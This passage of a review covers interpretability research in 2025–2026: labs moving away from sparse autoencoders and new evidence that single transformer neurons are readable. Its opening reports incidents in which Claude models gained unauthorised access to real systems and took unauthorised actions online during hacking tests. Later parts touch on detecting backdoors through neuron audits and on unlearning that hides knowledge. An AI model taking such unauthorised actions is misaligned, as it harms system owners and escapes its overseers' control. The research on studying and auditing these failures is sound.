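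A second reason is that models had caused real incidents that someone needed to explain. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems while being tested for hacking ability. A mistake in an outside organisation's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. Five days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during tests in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. In all these cases, the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

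Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Investigating such faults involves asking what a model was thinking when it acted, a question Lindsey considers natural for interpretability.

Anthropic's new position is close to DeepMind's, but the two teams gave different reasons for it. DeepMind relied heavily on the disappointing results of ambitious research. Lindsey's reasons here concern what models can now do and the harm they have already done, so they would apply even if SAEs had performed well.

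Anthropic had been doing pragmatic research before DeepMind's team gave it that name, and the influence probably went both ways. Lindsey, Marks and three other Anthropic researchers had commented on drafts of the December 2025 post, and the post's main example was Lindsey's work.

### Whether outside researchers followed DeepMind

DeepMind's March 2025 decision does not seem to have quickly redirected the field. That December, Nanda, Smith and colleagues on the DeepMind team wrote that most people in interpretability still seemed to prefer curiosity-driven basic science, and that research on SAEs was not very neglected. They had a reason to exaggerate, since they were trying to persuade people to change, but they knew the field well, and their impression agrees with the best count of papers. Most of the SAE studies that Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed date from 2025 or later. This rules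 out a sudden collapse but not a later decline, because many of these studies must have been under way before the decision.

Staff numbers would be a more direct test, because papers appear months after people choose their projects. But Nanda's July 2025 estimate covers the whole field and does not divide people by approach.

The topics studied in training programmes suggest a more limited influence. The MATS projects on reasoning models and misleading training data fit DeepMind's new priorities, but members of DeepMind's team supervised those projects. Meanwhile, Anthropic's fellows were improving SAEs and the Jacobian lens, and *Slouching Towards Interpretability* is by a researcher who was working on the theory of circuits under a different mentor. New researchers seem to take up their supervisors' interests, so a lab can redirect the people it trains without persuading anyone else.

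Readers of the forum LessWrong were not obviously persuaded either. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* appeared there four days after the December post and received 168 points from readers, slightly more than the post's 151. Votes are a crude measure of opinion and little evidence of what anyone went on to study, but they suggest that readers were still interested in the ambitious aim.

Even where outsiders did turn away from SAEs, DeepMind's decision may not have been the cause. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, had already warned that inserting one of the best SAEs into a model usually made it predict text as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Bushnaq thought many people outside the field had missed this because papers reported the damage on a scale that made it look small. An increase in prediction error from 1.5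 to 2.0 is much worse than an equal increase from 4.5 to 5.0. Nanda replied that this seemed true and that researchers did not know how to evaluate SAEs. By March 2025 the studies from Stanford and MIT had also appeared, so anyone who gave up on SAEs that spring had several reasons, and the dates alone don't show which ones mattered.

In its December post, the DeepMind team acknowledges that Casper, Jacob Steinhardt and Buck Shlegeris, who all worked outside the companies building AGI, had already argued for broadly the same approach. It also thanks Potts, among others, for making similar points earlier. DeepMind added the example of a leading team publicly changing its mind after spending most of a year on SAEs.

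## Whether single neurons were readable after all

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because they thought nobody could read a transformer's neurons one at a time. Many kept that belief even after they lost confidence in SAEs. In 2026 several groups tested it on newer models with better tools, and most found that neurons in MLP layers are much easier to read than earlier scores suggested.

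### The scores from 2023

The low scores came mainly from two projects. In the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 describe each of the 307,200 neurons in the largest GPT-2 model and then predict the neuron's activity from the description. According to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), the predictions correlated with the real activity at 0.8 or higher for more than 1,000 neurons, or roughly one in 300. For the vast majority, the descriptions did not capture what the neuron did.

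These scores partly reflected how good GPT-4 was at describing neurons. OpenAI reported that scores rose when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its first attempt, and that people still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4. Scores also rose for models trained with different activation functions, so some of the difficulty came from the network's design.

### What a neuron adds to the stream

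The 2023 scores depended mostly on which texts make a neuron fire. Researchers in 2026 paid more attention to what the neuron does when it fires. In the Llama and Qwen models that they studied, a neuron reads the residual stream h through two lists of weights, a gate g and a second list u:

a = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The neuron then adds a × w to the stream, where w is a direction that stays the same for every input.

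SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into numbers close to zero. If g · h is 4 and u · h is 2, the activation is about 7.9. If u · h is −2 instead, the activation is about −7.9, so the neuron adds the opposite direction, −w. If g · h is −4, the gate is nearly closed, so the neuron adds almost nothing.

Such a neuron can therefore fire strongly in either a positive or a negative direction, known as its poles. The texts that activate one pole may have nothing in common with those that activate the other. A single description of both would make the neuron look polysemantic, even if each pole is easy to describe separately.

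Looking at a neuron's outputs can resolve other apparent mixtures. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions have little in common, but the neuron adds the token "John" in both cases. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't include "John". The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the direction for "John" is −w. Shone and Dunlap used Anthropic's Jacobian lens to translate such directions into tokens.

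### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), from Stanford University and the nonprofit Transluce, asked how many neurons a behaviour needs before asking what each neuron means. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that test whether it makes verbs agree with their subjects. For example, "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have", not "has". They measured faithfulness much as Redwood had, by fixing every neuron outside a circuit at its average activation and checking how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained.

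A circuit of about 200 neurons was nearly perfectly faithful, and disabling only those neurons did almost as much damage as disabling every neuron. Circuits made of SAE latents were no smaller.

Earlier researchers had missed this partly because they compared SAEs not with neuron activations but with the coordinates of the MLP's output, each of which mixes contributions from every neuron in the layer. Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. The weak baseline had made SAEs look better than they were, a fault that the MIT researchers also suspected in Anthropic's classifier study.

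A better way of choosing neurons closed the rest of the gap. The usual method averages many gradients, which takes several passes through the model and gives noisy results in deep networks. Arora and colleagues instead used

score = (activation on the original sentence − activation on the altered one) × slope

The altered sentence switches the subject between singular and plural, and the slope is how fast the model's preference for the right verb changes with the neuron's activation. If a neuron's activation falls from 3 to 1 and the slope is 0.2, its score is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The team computed the slope while holding attention weights and other non-linear parts constant, much as Anthropic does in its attribution graphs. They tested the finished circuits in the unmodified model, so errors in this approximation could not have inflated the results.

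They then repeated Anthropic's Dallas experiment with neurons in place of transcoder latents. Their method found 257 neurons that were important for the answer "Austin", and they picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. The descriptions came from an earlier Transluce project, in which a language model wrote 20 descriptions of each neuron and researchers kept the one that best predicted its activations. The 23 neurons fell into six groups that matched Anthropic's, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. When the team suppressed the Texas group, Llama named the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

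Finding the same steps in a different model, with different units, makes it less likely that either team's result is an artifact of its method. But the team chose the 23 neurons for their descriptions, so they show only that some neurons are readable. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Li and Subramani found that circuits of neurons varied a lot from one example of a task to the next.

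### The car circuit

In October 2026 Cammarata argued that nearly all neurons are readable and that the field's doubts began with a misreading of an image model. The best-known example of superposition in "Zoom In" was a car feature that seemed to spread over dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah had found this circuit in 2019 and thought the network stored the car feature in a combination of neurons so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now says that nothing in the later layers reads that combination. The circuit was the only one of its kind shown in "Zoom In", and Cammarata knows of no other published example.

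Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, whose original last layer had almost no neurons that people could easily interpret. The retrained version used newer design changes that help deep layers learn, but had the same model size and training data. In that version, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. This is a problem for superposition as an explanation of the original network, because superposition is supposed to result from a shortage of neurons, and the new version had no more of them.

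Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest networks covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for cars where a larger one had several for different kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons caused unrelated concepts to share them, the smallest networks should have had the strangest mixtures.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining odd mixtures to recursive generalization, the essay's term for a neuron gradually coming to respond to related things during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron would probably call it polysemantic.

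This explanation is plausible for neurons that researchers have watched develop, but it could become too flexible, because a chain of small steps can link almost any two concepts. It would be more convincing if researchers could predict what a neuron will respond to next. There is also contrary evidence from AlexNet, an older image model. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that AlexNet's neurons gave a less complete and less understandable account of the network than principal components did. That would fit Cammarata's view that some older designs are messier, but it also means that not every network has readable neurons.

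### Neurons in large language models

Based on preliminary audits, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

Goodfire, where Cammarata works, published more detailed measurements in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total. Keeping the 320 strongest activations (7.8%) and setting the rest to zero raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%, so most of what these neurons contribute comes from their strongest activations.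 But as Bushnaq had warned about SAEs, a small rise in a good model's error can undo the benefit of a lot of training.

The team also traced which earlier parts of the model drove each neuron and which later parts used its output, then grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

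AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions, which the team tested in several ways:

- **Detection:** given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation:** the team removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that the test could have undone.
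- **Writing:** a model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is fairly easy to pass because random text rarely contains the concept. The test that involves writing new text is harder, since a description based on an accidental pattern would be unlikely to produce record activations. Even this test provides little evidence about a neuron's weaker activity.

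### Concepts, layers and facts

Shone, a fellow at Anthropic, and Dunlap, also at Anthropic, examined the main reasons researchers had given for abandoning neurons. One was that neurons respond to unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron active in many unrelated situations still passes their test if its output makes sense in each one.

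Another reason was that a model might represent the same concept differently in different layers, which would make it hard to relate neurons across layers. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. The outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

The third objection, that facts depend on many neurons, was right. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. But Shone and Dunlap found that these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This suggests how a model can store more facts than it has neurons. A thousand neurons form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, so a model could identify a great many facts by combining a few readable concepts at a time, without any neuron having to stand for several unrelated facts. Llama, for example, combined Texas with the idea of a capital to reach Austin.

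In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. They chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, with no further training and no labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually less well than trained classifiers. SAEs also did worse than trained classifiers in DeepMind's tests, but unlike neurons, they require training a dictionary first. Steering models with the chosen neurons worked about as well as using trained methods.

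Neurons also helped with auditing. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the original to find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into the model, such as backdoors. They also examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the forgetting methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. It matters most here that facts depend on many neurons, because blocking one route to a fact may leave others open.

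### How both sets of scores can be right

The 2023 and 2026 figures measure different things, so they contradict each other less directly than they seem to. Bricken and colleagues divided each neuron's range, from zero to its highest activation, into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. Tigges and colleagues found that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and they concentrated on those extremes.

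Anthropic's results suggest that how interpretable neurons seem depends heavily on which activations are used to judge them. In its 2022 study of the SoLU activation function, the company judged neurons by their strongest activations and called about 35% of those in ordinary transformers interpretable. A year later it used the whole range of activations, and the median neuron scored 0. Some of the difference may come from the models, since the 2023 model had only one layer.

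The better measure depends on the purpose. Strong activations are a good guide to how a model usually reaches its answers. To show that a neuron never takes part in deception, researchers would also need to know about its weak activations.

The score also depends on what counts as "one job", as Cammarata acknowledges. A Donald Trump neuron also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with him, and a *Titanic* neuron activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines. One rater might see a single broad concept where another sees several. Errors in the tools can also lower the score. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's supposedly unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the software missed because it used only the preceding text.

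Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion with a similar approach in *NeuronScope*. Their AI agents broke each neuron's activity into simple components, grouped these into distinct meanings and revised the descriptions after checking them against real activations. This revealed polysemanticity that simpler methods had missed, and the new descriptions matched the neurons' activity better. Goodfire's modes also allow a neuron to have several meanings, so part of the disagreement is about how different two meanings must be to count as separate.

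Whether single neurons are readable also depends on the model. *Darkness Visible* (2026) examined one layer of GPT-2 and identified only 27 individually readable neurons, classing about 3,040 as entangled. It suggests that SAEs should be most useful for the entangled ones. GPT-2 lacks the gates that newer models have, and Arora and colleagues suspect that gates and mixtures of experts make neurons more selective. If so, researchers in 2023 may have judged neurons correctly in the models they had, and their mistake was assuming that later models would be the same.

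Finally, the result may depend on the texts used for testing. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) asks how well the descriptions hold up on gibberish, attempts to get past safety training, and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. Researchers want interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so success on ordinary text would not be enough. testingthewaters suggests comparing an explanation's predictions with what someone could guess just by reading the prompt.

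### Larger models use more neurons

Goodfire's figure of 7.8% comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model must keep on each token for its prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9%.

In all four families of dense models, meaning those without separate experts, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needs rises by a factor of about

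36 × 21.5 / 37.9 ≈ 20

The other families showed smaller increases:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

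The study also found that Goodfire's figure leaves out part of the model. Besides the experts the router chooses, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Goodfire left it untouched. When the shared expert's roughly 500 neurons are included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, keeping 12% of them was enough to stay within the same limit.

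Some of the neurons' apparent selectivity may come from the router. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective because the router had already sent similar tokens to the same expert. Sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The study did not include this check for Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

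These findings limit how useful readable neurons are more than they undermine the claim that neurons are readable. A person can't follow 286,000 neurons for every token, even with a perfect description of each. A particular behaviour may involve far fewer, as the agreement task did, but a full account of a large model would require grouping neurons. The study did not test Cammarata's estimate that 90% of poles have one main job, though inneratom-ai plans to.

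### What remains of superposition

Part of the argument for superposition still holds, but it applies better to the residual stream than to neurons. If each layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, a model with 96 layers has 384 neurons for every dimension of the stream. These neurons all add their outputs to the same stream, so their output directions must overlap.

In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where space is scarce, but thinks that superposition in the neurons as well would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. Linsefors also cites a Goodfire method for breaking a model's weights into components, which found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If the neurons were in superposition,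 one would expect more components than neurons, unless the method missed some.

Even if every neuron is readable, researchers who read a circuit straight from the weights could mistake an accidental connection for part of the mechanism. Because of overlap in the stream, two units in different layers will usually have some connection, whether or not it is useful to the model. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. Anthropic had found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that were never active together in millions of tokens.

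In August 2026, Turner and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team still described neurons as polysemantic, because each one contributes to different features in different contexts. Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend partly on the definition. The neuron that adds "John" has one output, but that output contributes to a fact about software in one context and to a fact about the Bible in another.

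The new evidence weakens the case for using SAEs or transcoders to replace an MLP's neurons, as Anthropic did in 2023 and again in its attribution graphs. It doesn't apply to SAEs that read the residual stream, such as those for Claude 3 Sonnet and those in DeepMind's probing tests. Nobody expected the stream's individual coordinates to be meaningful, so researchers still need some way to find directions there, although they can now also ask which neurons write to those directions.

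The return to neurons began mostly outside the leading labs. inneratom-ai credits Transluce with showing in November 2025 that circuits of neurons can be small and faithful, and Tigges and colleagues cite that line of work among the research they continue. Goodfire followed in October 2026, and Shone and Dunlap's two posts appeared on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog on 23 November. But some people at Goodfire had helped make the original case against neurons. Cammarata co-wrote "Zoom In" and had the initial idea for OpenAI's 2023 project, and McGrath, a co-author of the companion paper, had worked out part of the mathematics of superposition.
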